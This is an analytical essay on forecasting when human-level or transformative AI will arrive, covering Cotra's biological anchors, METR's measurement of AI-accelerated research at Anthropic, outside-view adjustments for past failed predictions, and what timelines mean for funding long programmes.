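Forecasters since 2016 have underestimated progress more often than they have overestimated it, but we can't tell from their record on milestones whether they are repeating Simon and Minsky's mistake about human-level AI. Simon and Minsky got no useful feedback until their deadlines had passed, and they had no good estimate of how much work remained. How closely today's forecasters resemble them depends on whether either of those problems has changed.

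### What experts need in order to judge well

According to the psychological research behind Armstrong and Sotala's doubts about AI experts, experts judge better when they get quick feedback and repeat similar tasks. They also do better when they can break a problem into parts, analyse it objectively and agree on what they are looking at. In 2012, predicting the date of AI clearly met only one condition on Armstrong and Sotala's list, that people expect and allow some errors.

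The table applies the main conditions to an early forecaster and to two tasks that forecasters attempt now.

| Condition | Dating human-level AI in 1965 | Predicting next year's test scores | Dating human-level AI in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quick feedback | None | Within months | Only on intermediate steps |
| Repeated task | No | Yes | No |
| Problem splits into parts | Hardly anyone tried | Yes | Partly |
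| Objective analysis | Little to measure | Trends in past scores | Trends, but no agreed end point |
| Experts agree on what they see | No | Mostly | No |

Benchmarks and trends in computing power give forecasters better feedback than their predecessors had. A forecaster in 2026 can find out within a year that progress is faster than expected, and many have changed their predicted dates as a result. But this feedback covers only the speed of progress, not how much work remains.

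The feedback may also be getting worse. A November update for METR, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), reports that the abilities that matter for AI research are becoming harder to measure. Forecasters can't use a test that every new model passes to measure how much better the latest one is.

### Steady work and insight

In his paper with Sotala, Armstrong also contrasted things that arrive through steady work, which they called "grind", with things that need an insight. Mathematicians seldom try to predict when someone will solve a major problem, because they know how hard insight is to predict. Armstrong and Sotala's examples were the Riemann hypothesis, which dates from 1859, and P versus NP, the question of whether every problem whose solutions are easy to check is also easy to solve. They thought AI might be even harder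 to predict, because mathematicians at least knew what they had to prove, while nobody could list the insights AI still needed.

P versus NP is still open, but a proof of the Riemann hypothesis came in November 2026, with the help of AI. The hypothesis was 153 years old in 2012, so the *n* / (*n* + *t*) rule would have given it about an 8% chance of being settled by the end of 2026. The surprise fits Armstrong and Sotala's view that nobody can predict when an insight will come. It also weakens their distinction between insight and grind, because if machines can produce mathematical ideas and companies can pay for more machine time, some insights become a matter of grind.

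Armstrong and Sotala would accept a forecast based on grind only if the forecaster showed that grind was enough, which predictions from hardware trends usually did not do. Evidence from the past six years partly fills this gap. In *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, Alexander (2026) points out that the scaling laws, which relate a model's performance to the computing power used to train it, have mostly held. He finds only two sharp changes of pace in the history of AI. Training runs began growing faster around 2010, and time horizons began growing faster around 2024, when developers started giving models more computing power while they work on an answer. So grind has been enough for the progress since 2020, though it may not be enough to get the rest of the way to human-level AI.

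### The biological anchors report

The most thorough forecast based on grind is Ajeya Cotra's 2020 report for Open Philanthropy. Its target was transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world about as much as the industrial revolution did. The method has three steps:

1. Estimate how much computing power it would take to train such an AI with the algorithms of 2020. Cotra based the estimates on biology, which is why she called them anchors. Several start from the computing power of a human brain and differ in how long the tasks are that the AI must learn, from seconds to years. Another counts all the computation in animal brains over the course of evolution.
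2. Project the growth of effective computing power, which is the computing power developers can afford multiplied by how efficiently their algorithms use it.
3. Find the year in which the second quantity reaches the first.

Nobody knew which anchor was right, so Cotra took a weighted average. According to Epoch AI, the anchors together got 90% of the weight, and the other 10% was reserved for the possibility that all of them were much too low. *Biological Anchors* gives a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2031, 50% by 2052 and almost 80% by 2100. That leaves a little over 20% for arrival after 2100 or never, up to half of which comes from the reserved 10%.

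#### Yudkowsky's objections

Yudkowsky's best-known complaint is that a date about thirty years away fits Platt's law suspiciously well. One of his better arguments, in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, is that brains and computers use computing power so differently that the amount a brain uses is no guide to the amount an AI needs. Similarly, a brain runs on about 20 watts, but nobody would predict that AI will arrive in the year engineers can first supply a computer with 20 watts.

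He also argued that such estimates will predictably come out too late. Researchers keep learning, so the most efficient way to build an AI in 2040 will probably be one that nobody knew in 2020. Cotra had allowed for this by assuming that better algorithms would halve the computing power needed every two to three years. Yudkowsky checked that assumption against the past. At that rate, algorithms would have become about 50 times more efficient between 2006 and 2021, so researchers with 2006 techniques should have been able to match any result from 2021 by using 50 times as much computing power, which he didn't believe they could.

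#### Which numbers were wrong

Alexander's retrospective relies on a 2025 comparison by John Crox, who checked the assumptions of Cotra and of a later model by Davidson against data from Epoch AI. Both were close on how much companies would spend and how quickly computing would get cheaper, but they didn't account for companies training their models for longer. Their main error was expecting algorithms to improve by about 30% a year, when they improved by about 200%. Because of these two errors, they predicted that effective computing power would grow 3.6-fold each year, but it grew 10.7-fold.

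A simplified calculation shows how much each error matters. Suppose transformative AI needs a trillion times the effective computing power of 2020, and growth is constant. (Cotra did not assume constant growth, so her median was later than the first row implies.)

| Yearly growth in computing power | Yearly gain from algorithms | Combined | Years to grow a trillionfold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.8× (expected) | 1.3× (expected) | 3.6× | 22 |
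| 3.6× (actual) | 1.3× (expected) | 4.7× | 18 |
| 2.8× (expected) | 3.0× (actual) | 8.3× | 13 |
| 3.6× (actual) | 3.0× (actual) | 10.7× | 12 |

Correcting only the assumption about algorithms removes about nine of the ten years. When Crox put the actual growth rates into Davidson's model, its median moved from 2043 to 2030.

Cotra's figure for algorithms came mainly from one study of image recognition, the source of the 44-fold improvement that Davidson also used. The study implied a gain of about 68% a year, which Cotra reduced because researchers can aim directly at a narrow benchmark but not yet at a transformative system. Later research found that efficiency improves up to ten times faster on hard tasks, where there is still a lot to gain, than on easy ones like image recognition. Cotra was cautious about progress, as the history of failed predictions would suggest, and this caution made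 the forecast worse. Without the reduction, the figure in the first row of the table would be 18 years.

Cotra had also warned that she had spent less time on algorithms than on any other part of the model. Few critics singled this out. The blogger Nostalgebraist mentioned it almost as an aside, while arguing that the whole model depended on one or two doubtful numbers. The AI researcher Marius Hobbhahn objected that Cotra had used single values instead of ranges, which made the forecast look too certain. The report gave less than a 10% chance to arrival dates as early as the median of a typical forecast today.

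Alexander's conclusion that the report's date was about twenty years too late is premature, because transformative AI has not arrived and the corrected date of 2030 is also a forecast. Crox's data show that Cotra underestimated the speed of progress, but they can't show whether the anchors correctly estimate how much compute transformative AI requires. If the real requirement is far higher, both 2030 and 2052 could be too early.

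#### Whether the date keeps moving back

Part of Cotra's method would make the predicted date recede whenever someone repeated the calculation. Cotra assumed that the algorithms of 2020 were about 300 times less efficient than the brain, judging partly from how dialysis machines compare with kidneys and solar panels with leaves. In a comment that Alexander reprinted in *Open Thread 422*, David Schneider-Joseph pointed out that most of these comparisons would have given a similar answer twenty years earlier or later. Anyone who repeated the calculation in 2040 would therefore start from the same 300-fold gap, as if algorithms had not improved since 2020.

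The resulting delay depends on how much of the growth in effective computing power comes from algorithms. With Cotra's growth rates, the share is about a fifth, so repeating the method after twenty years would give a date about four years later. With the actual rates, the share is nearly half, and the date would be about nine years later. Under Platt's law the date would be a full twenty years later, so this flaw can't explain the law alone.

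In *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines*, however, Cotra (2022) moved her own forecast earlier, raising the chance of transformative AI by 2036 to 35% and giving 60% by 2050. She had seen unexpectedly fast progress, but some of the change came from lowering her threshold for what counts as transformative.

### AI that speeds up AI research

Good expected machines to design their own successors, but in the 1960s nobody could measure whether they were helping. The most detailed measurement so far, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), is the source of the estimate that Anthropic is improving its models about twice as fast as before. METR's staff spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewed about fifteen of its employees.

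The public evidence is mostly an index that combines benchmark scores. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), Anthropic's scores on it have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses give figures from 1.1 to 2.9. Including models from all developers reduces the figure to 1.4, possibly because the index underrated Anthropic's earlier models and so exaggerated the acceleration.

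Outsiders can't check most of the rest because Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative, including the reasons for thinking that AI caused most of the acceleration. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that someone who looks only at released models can still argue for a single jump followed by the old rate of progress. The doubling appears when unreleased models are included. But METR took no payment from Anthropic, and Mowshowitz says its team had not expected a substantial acceleration. Its conclusion is therefore more credible than the same claim from people who had predicted one.

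A few weeks earlier, Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) reached a different conclusion about Google's own research. It found no significant acceleration of the whole process, although AI had automated some parts. Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026) adds that about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute, even though AI wrote most of the code. But in late November Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of Google DeepMind's leaders, told an interviewer that AI's help in building its successors was a major factor in the lab's recent gains.

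Both companies' results could be right. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains why large gains for researchers may have only a small effect on overall progress. She assumes that progress in algorithms depends equally on researchers' labour, *L*, and on the computing power available for experiments, *C*:

progress in algorithms ∝ √(*L* × *C*).

Algorithms must improve two to three times as fast to double overall progress, because computing power for training, the other source of progress, has not sped up. If *C* stays the same, doubling the pace of algorithmic progress takes four times as much labour, and tripling it takes nine times as much. Easy ideas also run out sooner when research goes faster, so Cotra settles on about 10 times as much labour.

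On the same assumptions, AI that doubled researchers' output would raise overall progress by only about 20 to 30%. A company could easily miss an effect of that size, or reasonably call it insignificant.

Cotra notes that her estimate is close to the 12-fold gain that Anthropic's staff informally report, but this is weak support. When METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic risk report in May, it found that a staff survey on AI use provided little evidence about risk, partly because the sample was small and people find such questions hard to answer accurately.

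Cotra writes that a naive extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year if the acceleration feeds on itself, but one year of data can't show whether it will. METR saw no obvious bottleneck to progress speeding up further over the next year. By Cotra's formula, however, each further doubling of progress in algorithms requires four times the labour unless experiments also get more computing power. It seems likely that AI is now speeding up research in at least one leading company, which none of the forecasters before 2000 could say, but how far the speed-up will go is much less certain.

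### The first-step fallacy

People who think the old record still applies can point out that earlier booms had real successes too. The expert system R1 saved its owner tens of millions of dollars a year but brought human-level AI no closer. Dreyfus later used the term "first-step fallacy" for the mistake of treating an early success as proof that the remaining steps will be similar. His brother Stuart compared it to saying that the first monkey to climb a tree was making progress towards landing on the moon.

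One important difference today is that a single language model can write software, answer medical questions and prove theorems. Engineers had to write a new set of rules for each expert system, so success with computer orders did not help with medicine. This breadth is good evidence that the language model method works across many kinds of task, but the remaining tasks may be unlike those it already does well.

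How far AI seems to have come depends on whether one measures task length in hours or in doublings. Alexander wrote in February 2026 that AI systems could do most tasks that take people seconds and were close to handling tasks that take a day. Suppose human-level AI must be able to complete a project that takes a person a working year, or about 2,000 hours. An eight-hour task is 0.4% of that, so measured in hours, AI seems to have barely started. But going from a ten-second task to an eight-hour one takes about 11.5 doublings, and going from ten seconds to a working year takes about 19.5, so measured in doublings, AI is almost 60% of the way there. At one doubling every 170 days, the rate that Greenblatt extrapolated in 2025, the rest would take less than four years.

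Counting in doublings is reasonable because time horizons have grown that way so far, but it would be a fallacy to assume that they must continue to. A year-long project may require abilities that no one-day task tests, such as noticing in month seven that the original plan was wrong. But AI may not need to work on one task for a whole year. Alexander argues that people can split most long projects into shorter tasks, and that employees often leave mid-project without ruining it.

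### Work that the tests leave out

*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) cautions that much of METR's evidence comes from tasks with clear answers, so it may not apply to messier work. Tests often use such tasks because they are easy to mark, and companies can train AI on them for the same reason. A high score may therefore exaggerate what AI can do on other work.

Rodney Brooks has done more than any other sceptic to make his views checkable. In January 2018 he published a list of dated predictions about self-driving cars, robotics, AI and space travel, and he has graded it every New Year's Day since. One is that no robot will seem as intelligent, attentive and faithful as a dog before 2048. Like any sceptical prediction, it can be proved wrong only if somebody builds what it rules out.

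The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect slow change for a different reason. Their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology* separates inventing new methods from using them in products and from getting those products adopted. They expect the last two to take decades in many fields because organisations have to change how they work. Similarly, factory owners took decades to get the full benefit of electricity because they had to redesign their factories around it.

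These are good arguments for a long delay before AI does most of the world's work, but much weaker arguments for a long delay before human-level AI, which only needs to be able to do intellectual work. A machine could meet that threshold without being able to do physical work or being widely used. A forecaster should therefore give a very late arrival more probability for full automation of labour than for human-level AI.

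### Limits on chips, power and money

Moravec's forecasts relied on cheaper hardware, while recent growth in computing power has also relied on companies spending much more each year. Spending can't keep rising that fast, and Greenblatt expected growth in computing power to start slowing around 2029. Each new generation of models needs more chips, electricity and money than the last, and a shortage of any one of them would slow that growth.

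Revenue has so far kept pace. Todd (2026) found in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that the leading companies' revenue grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of 8-fold in early 2026. That growth must slow well within three years. The revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic alone passed $100 billion a year in July, and three more years of 8-fold growth would bring it to about $51 trillion, close to half of the world's current annual output. Even with slower growth, revenue could still pay for enormous data centres.

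The calculations with different clocks showed that the chance of late arrival rises sharply once effort stops growing. If growth in computing power slows before human-level AI arrives, progress will depend mostly on better algorithms, and the wait could be long. This possibility is a stronger reason for a fat right tail than Minsky's missed deadline, because it gives a specific cause for the delay and a rough start date. AI that improves algorithms could still make up for some of the lost growth.

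### Who names the early dates

Company leaders have obvious reasons to name early dates, because they are raising money and recruiting staff. According to Armstrong and Sotala, managers estimate the length of projects well mainly when they are not involved themselves, which is a less cynical reason to doubt those dates. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* credits Anthropic for making a prediction but puts the chance of powerful AI by then at only about 6%.

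Companies also have a reason to be cautious about claiming that AI speeds up research, though, since reporting a large speedup can trigger their own safety rules. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that models from July had already crossed a warning threshold that Anthropic's August report treated as uncrossed. Companies' incentives therefore don't all favour early dates, and they can't explain why academics and superforecasters have underestimated progress too.

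### Observations that would favour each side

Most of the evidence so far concerns speed. People who disagree about human-level AI often expect similar test scores next year, so the most useful observations are those they would predict differently.

| What to watch | Favours a break with the past | Favours the old pattern |
|---|---|---|
| Pace of progress at Anthropic | Stays doubled or rises further without faster growth in computing power | Falls back towards the earlier rate |
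| Other developers | Google and others measure a similar speed-up | They still find none after adopting similar tools |
| Projects lasting months | AI completes them to the satisfaction of the people who need the results | Scores rise but long projects still need constant human correction |
| Growth in computing power slows | Better algorithms keep progress going | Progress slows with it |
| Repeated forecasts | Dates stay put or move earlier | Dates start moving back about a year per year |

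Anthropic's early 2027 date will pass first, but a miss would be only weak evidence that the old pattern still holds, because few outside forecasters expected the date to be right. Long projects are a better test. If AI systems can handle tasks that take a person a week but still can't manage a three-month project after several more years of rising scores, Dreyfus's comparison of AI progress to a monkey climbing a tree to reach the moon will have been fair.

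## Adjusting a present-day forecast

Correcting a forecast for the failures of past predictions requires first choosing a forecast, and those published in 2026 are decades apart. In November, Lifland and colleagues at the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, wrote that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027. Toby Ord's March essay for Forethought gives a median of 2038 for transformative AI. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports medians of 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters. Part of the gap exists because the forecasts are for different milestones.

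| Forecast | What has to arrive | Central estimate | Spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifland and colleagues, November | AI researchers that a company would choose over the best human researchers working without AI | Probably 2027 | Their models run from February 2027 to mid-2028 |
| Lifland and colleagues, November | AI better than top experts at virtually all tasks | 35 to 65% before 2028 | |
| Ord, March | AI that could take over the world if its aims were wrong, and that doubles the pace of science and technology | 2038 | 80% interval of 3 to 100 years |
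| Forecasting Research Institute, April and May | AI that outperforms 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost | 2050 (experts), 2047 (superforecasters) | Experts: 25% by 2039, 75% by 2065 |

Two of these forecasts are also conditional. Lifland and colleagues assume that nobody deliberately slows AI down by much, although they call for a pause themselves. A reader who thinks a pause is likely should give later dates more probability than they do.

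The institute's median date of 2050 assumes that AGI arrives before 2100, which the median expert thought 80% likely. Without that assumption, the experts gave about a 40% chance of AGI by 2050 and 60% to later or never, and their median is around 2057. These figures are rough because they come from multiplying the median answers to two questions. The experts were predicting when most of the panel would agree that AGI exists, which could be some time after it arrives. The survey closed on 11 May, before OpenAI published an AI's solution to the Navier–Stokes problem and METR reported faster progress at Anthropic.

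### Ord's case for a broad distribution

Ord gives two reasons for such a wide interval, neither of which is the failure of old predictions. One is that well-informed people disagree. In January 2025, Dario Amodei thought that AI smarter than almost all humans at almost all things would most likely come in 2026 or 2027, while Ege Erdil's median for the full automation of remote work is 2045. Ord argues that to hold a narrow forecast, people must think it very unlikely that some of their peers see things more clearly than they do, even though this happens half the time.

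Ord's other reason is that most experts are unsure themselves. In a set of leading forecasts that Epoch AI collected in 2023, every 80% interval was at least fifty years wide. That year, Kokotajlo, Cotra and Erdil had very different medians for when AI could replace 99% of remote jobs, but their distributions overlapped considerably. Ord thinks combining the three distributions would give a reader a reasonable forecast.

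Tetlock and Karger found that individual uncertainty and disagreement each account for roughly half of the variation in their experts' forecasts. The total variance of a group's forecast is

average variance within each expert's forecast + variance between the experts' central estimates.

If the two parts are equal, the total variance is twice that of a typical expert's forecast, and the standard deviation is √2, or about 1.4, times as large. A range taken from one typical expert's distribution would therefore be about 30% too narrow. The finding covers all the panel's questions, so the figure for arrival dates could be different.

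Disagreement is a weaker reason for forecasting a wide range of dates when people are predicting different events, as Amodei and Erdil were. It is also a weaker reason if one side has a better record, but the forecasts scored since 2016 don't show who is better at predicting arrival dates. Ord's second reason avoids both problems because it relies on what each forecaster says about a single event.

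Ord's forecast already has a large right tail. If the probability that human-level AI has not yet arrived falls exponentially from 50% in 2038 to 10% a century from now, it is about 40% in 2050. It may be somewhat lower if the decline is faster at first. A reader can therefore conclude that there is a substantial chance of late arrival without citing Minsky's or Simon's predictions.

### A worked adjustment

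Suppose a forecaster studies trends in computing power and test scores, and gives human-level AI a 50% chance of arriving by the end of 2030 and a 10% chance of arriving after 2050 or never. These figures are close to Kokotajlo's distribution from early 2026, though his threshold was higher.

The forecaster now wants to allow for the possibility that the trends are no guide at all. One way is to give some weight, *w*, to the *n* / (*n* + *t*) rule, which uses only the 70 years of waiting so far and puts 70/94, or 74%, after 2050. The adjusted chance of arrival after 2050 is

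(1 − *w*) × 10% + *w* × 74%.

With a weight of 20%, the tail probability is 8% + 15%, or 23%. Each extra percentage point of weight adds about 0.64 percentage points.

Finding the new median requires an assumption about the years between 2030 and 2050. If the forecaster's remaining probability falls exponentially from 50% to 10% over those 20 years, the chance that human-level AI has still not arrived *s* years after 2030 is

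0.8 × 0.5 × 5^(−*s*/20) + 0.2 × 70 / (74 + *s*).

After the adjustment, the probability that human-level AI has not yet arrived is 59% at the end of 2030, 52% at the end of 2032 and just under 50% at the end of 2033. The adjustment more than doubles the probability of arrival after 2050 but moves the median only from 2030 to 2033, because the original forecast has a lot of probability in the early 2030s. The adjustment lowers the chance of arrival by 2030 by nine percentage points, but the adjusted chance rises by that much within the next three years.

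The next table repeats the calculation with other weights and clocks. Each cell gives the chance of arrival after 2050, then the median. As before, the effort clocks assume that total effort has grown 7% a year up to now.

| Outside view | Its own chance after 2050 | 5% weight | 20% weight | 40% weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calendar years | 74% | 13%, 2031 | 23%, 2033 | 36%, 2038 |
| Total effort, which keeps growing | 19% | 10%, 2031 | 12%, 2032 | 13%, 2033 |
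| Total effort, with annual effort now level | 37% | 11%, 2031 | 15%, 2032 | 21%, 2034 |
| 1% increases in effort, with annual effort now level | 83% | 14%, 2031 | 25%, 2033 | 39%, 2039 |

If effort keeps growing and each unit of effort is equally likely to succeed, even a 40% weight adds only about three percentage points to the probability of a late arrival. Justifying a much larger increase therefore requires believing both that the trends may be no guide and that past failures should be measured by the years that passed, or something close to that, rather than by the effort spent.

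The difference is larger for later dates. With a 20% weight on the calendar rule, about 10% of the probability falls after 2100, and almost all of it comes from the rule. The original forecast, extended at the same exponential rate, has about 0.2% after 2100.

### Choosing the weight

The weight given to the calendar rule is the probability that the forecaster's model is so wrong that the length of the wait is a better guide. It is not the share of old predictions that failed, so a present forecaster shouldn't give the rule a weight of 100% just because all six of the reliable early predictions failed.

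Other forecasters have made similar choices. Cotra reserved 10% for the possibility that all the biological anchors were much too low. Davidson gave the calendar clock an initial weight of 50% in the most cautious of three scenarios, 30% in the central one and 10% in the most aggressive, and chose these weights by intuition. A range of 5% to 40% for *w* is therefore not excessive.

The calendar rule treats success in the first years of AI research as almost certain, so it has done very badly as a hypothesis from 1956. Davidson (2021), in *Report on Semi-informative Priors for AI timelines (Open Philanthropy)*, gives an example using Laplace's rule, which has the same fault. Someone who began in 1956 with 80% on Laplace's rule and 20% on AGI being impossible would by 2020 have put 92% on its being impossible and 1.6% on AGI by 2036. Replacing Laplace's rule with one that starts at a 1/100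 chance per year would raise the 1.6% to 6.3%, because the less optimistic rule loses less probability over the years without AGI.

This fault has little effect on the worked example. Davidson's preferred starting chance of 1/300 a year gives a 94% chance that human-level AI arrives after 2050, instead of 74%. At a 20% weight, this raises the adjusted forecast's chance of arrival after 2050 from 23% to 27%, and the median is 2034.

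A sudden change in an inside view is a reason to trust it less, but not necessarily a reason to expect late arrival. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* reported that the AI Futures team's dates had barely changed and that the team felt somewhat more confident. Three months later, METR's estimate of the speed-up at Anthropic was far above what the team's model had forecast. The model was probably wrong about something important, but it had underestimated progress, so giving the calendar rule more weight in response would move the forecast in the wrong direction.

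Forecasters can check a weight on the calendar rule by the chance it implies that human-level AI arrives after 2100 or never. A weight of 40% implies a chance of about 20%, and a weight of 20% implies 10%. A forecaster who finds 20% far too high should choose a weight below 40%, while one who finds 10% too low should choose a weight above 20% or name an obstacle that could last a century.

The weight on the calendar rule also changes as time passes. In the worked example, the rule gives a long expected wait, so each year without human-level AI is evidence for it. If human-level AI still had not arrived, the rule's weight would rise from 20% to 32% by the end of 2030, 41% by the end of 2036 and 65% by the end of 2050. If 2030 ended without human-level AI, the new median would be 2044, with no separate penalty needed for having missed 2030.

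### Counting the record twice

Sometimes the published forecast already includes an adjustment. AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* describes how Eli Lifland reached his forecasts. In 2021 his median was 2060, and he generally assumed that people interested in AI safety were biased towards early dates or selected for expecting them. In April 2025 his models gave medians of 2027 and 2028 for a superhuman coder, but he chose 2030 because the models might be flawed or leave something out, and because other methods seemed to give later dates. A reader who added a few years to his forecast for model error would be making the same correction twice.

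This mistake can change the forecast substantially. Suppose the 10% tail in the worked example already included a 10% weight on the calendar rule. The forecaster's own model must then have given only about a 3% chance of arrival after 2050. Raising the rule's total weight to 20% would give a tail of 17%. Mixing the rule into the published forecast at a 20% weight instead gives 23%, because the forecaster's earlier allowance is still included and the rule's total weight becomes 28%.

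Kokotajlo's early 2026 distribution also had a fat tail before anyone adjusted it. According to Ord, it gave a 37% chance of arrival after the next presidential term, which ends in January 2033, and a 24% chance of arrival after the following term, which ends in 2037. It gave more than a 10% chance of arrival after 2050. The hazard rate, which is the chance of arrival in a given year if it hasn't happened yet, therefore averaged about 10% between 2033 and 2037 and at most about 6% from then until 2050. Anyone adjusting such a forecast should first find out why it has a fat tail.

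An outside view can also count past failures twice. Nuño Sempere, a reader of Davidson's report, asked whether this had happened there. Davidson had chosen a low starting probability partly because AGI is a "highly ambitious" technology, and had then lowered it for the years without success. But perhaps people only know that AGI is so ambitious because those years passed without it. Davidson replied that the description would have been fair in 1956, since AGI would automate nearly all labour. He conceded that knowing about the failures might have influenced his range, which would make it too conservative. This influence can't be fully removed, because anyone choosing a starting probability now already knows about the failures.

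### Thresholds, medians and recent errors

An adjustment can also go wrong when the forecast and the record concern different events. For example, averaging 2027, the AI Futures team's date for replacing AI researchers, with 2116, the surveyed researchers' date for automating every occupation, gives about 2071, which isn't a forecast of either event.

Even forecasts by the same people can be hard to compare. In April, Kokotajlo and colleagues gave mid-2028 as Kokotajlo's median for AI so useful that a company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using it. The 2027 date from November is for AI that can replace the researchers too, which is harder. The team's expectations therefore moved earlier by more than the difference between the two dates.

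A reader who doubts only the tail of the forecast should leave the rest unchanged. Moving the whole distribution in the worked example about ten years later would put 23% after 2050, as the mixture does. But the median would be 2041 instead of 2033, and the forecast would give no chance of human-level AI before 2037. The mixture still gives a 41% chance by the end of 2030.

The forecaster could also make a late arrival more likely without changing the median. Keeping the 50% chance by 2030 but lowering the later hazard rate from about 8% to 4% a year again leaves a 23% chance of arrival after 2050. This adjustment suits someone who trusts the trends for a few years but expects them to weaken if growth in computing power slows.

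Recent forecasting errors are a reason to adjust forecasts in both directions. In early 2025, Todd compromised between the old trend and the new one, much like giving an outside view a 50% weight, and this made his forecasts worse.

*AI 2027*, on the other hand, predicted somewhat faster progress than occurred. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* estimates that events were taking 1.1 to 1.4 times as long as in the scenario. Stretching every wait in the worked example by those ratios moves the median to 2031 or 2032 and puts 12 to 17% of the probability after 2050. This correction is reasonable for a forecaster as aggressive as the *AI 2027* team was, but it would make most other recent forecasts worse.

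### Whether adding ten years would have helped

The simplest way to adjust for past failed predictions is to add a fixed number of years to any new forecast. Forecasts from 2016 to 2022 allow a rough test of this rule. The table compares them with the same people's later medians, or with a later survey of the same field. The last two columns show the gap between the original and later forecasts, before and after adding ten years to the original.

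| Forecast | Median then | Later median | Without the rule | With ten years added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, every task, 2016 | 2061 | 2047 (2023) | 14 years later | 24 years later |
| Kokotajlo, 2018 | 2070 | 2030 (January 2026) | 40 years later | 50 years later |
| Cotra, 2020 | 2050 | 2040 (2022) | 10 years later | 20 years later |
| Lifland, 2021 | 2060 | 2035 (January 2026) | 25 years later | 35 years later |
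| AI researchers, every task, 2022 | 2060 | 2047 (2023) | 13 years later | 23 years later |
| Lifland, July 2022 | 2050 | 2035 (January 2026) | 15 years later | 25 years later |
| Kokotajlo, December 2022 | 2027 | 2030 (January 2026) | 3 years earlier | 7 years later |

The rule would have moved every forecast further from the later view. Only Kokotajlo's December 2022 forecast needed any delay, and ten years was too much. (His 2018 date is a rough guess, which the AI Futures Project worked out from the 30% chance he gave to arrival by 2040.)

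The later medians are themselves forecasts, though, and they could all be wrong. If human-level AI doesn't arrive until 2080, the rule would have improved every row. In general, adding *d* years to a forecast of year *m* brings it closer to the truth only if the event happens after

*m* + *d*/2.

Adding ten years to the researchers' forecast of 2061 improves it only if human-level AI arrives after 2066. The Forecasting Research Institute's experts, whose median without the condition is around 2057, would expect the addition to make that forecast worse. For Kokotajlo's forecast of 2027, the threshold is 2032, so the extra ten years would have helped if Ord's median of 2038 is about right. These comparisons are loose because the forecasts use different thresholds for human-level AI, but they show why one fixed delay can't suit every forecast. Kokotajlo's median moved 43 years between 2018 and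 2022, so the right correction depended more on which of his forecasts a reader picked than on the record from the 1960s.

Milestones with known outcomes provide a firmer test. The researchers surveyed in 2016 expected AI to reach eleven of 32 milestones by 2023, and it reached eleven, though not all the same ones. Adding ten years to their dates would have put every milestone in 2026 or later, so the adjusted forecast would have been zero milestones by 2023. But these were short-term forecasts of narrow tasks, and the case for adding a delay is stronger for human-level AI.

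### Funding work that takes decades

For a donor, how much it matters whether the chance of arrival after 2050 is 10% or 23% depends on how long a programme takes to produce results. In the table, a programme is assumed to be worthless if human-level AI arrives first.

| Results due at the end of | Chance of being in time, original forecast | With 20% on the calendar rule | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
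| 2030 | 50% | 59% | 1.2 |
| 2036 | 31% | 42% | 1.4 |
| 2050 | 10% | 23% | 2.3 |
| 2075 | 1.3% | 13% | About 10 |

The adjustment barely affects the expected value of a four-year project, but it more than doubles that of a programme that takes until 2050. To match work that has almost immediate benefits, the 2050 programme would have to do ten times as much good under the original forecast and about 4.4 times as much under the adjusted one. A donor who expected it to do five times as much good should therefore fund it only under the adjusted forecast. With a 5% weight, or a 20% weight on a clock that counts steadily growing effort, the programme would need to do about eight times as much good, so the donor should turn it down.

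Such large multiples are possible for work that compounds. In 2009, Ord and the philosopher William MacAskill launched Giving What We Can, which encourages people to donate much of their income, and more than 10,000 people have since joined. Ord guesses that when someone's best option takes five to ten years to produce results, it remains the best about half the time after accounting for AI. AI safety work is a partial exception, because early work is more valuable when fewer people are doing it now than probably will be later.

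The donor should also consider what the world would be like if the programme did finish in time. Nine years before Ord's essay there were no large language models, and by 2050 the leading companies, the main technologies and the governments in charge could all be different. A programme to train researchers or build an institution could adapt to such changes, but one designed around the present American administration or today's leading AI company probably couldn't, so even the 23% is too high for it.
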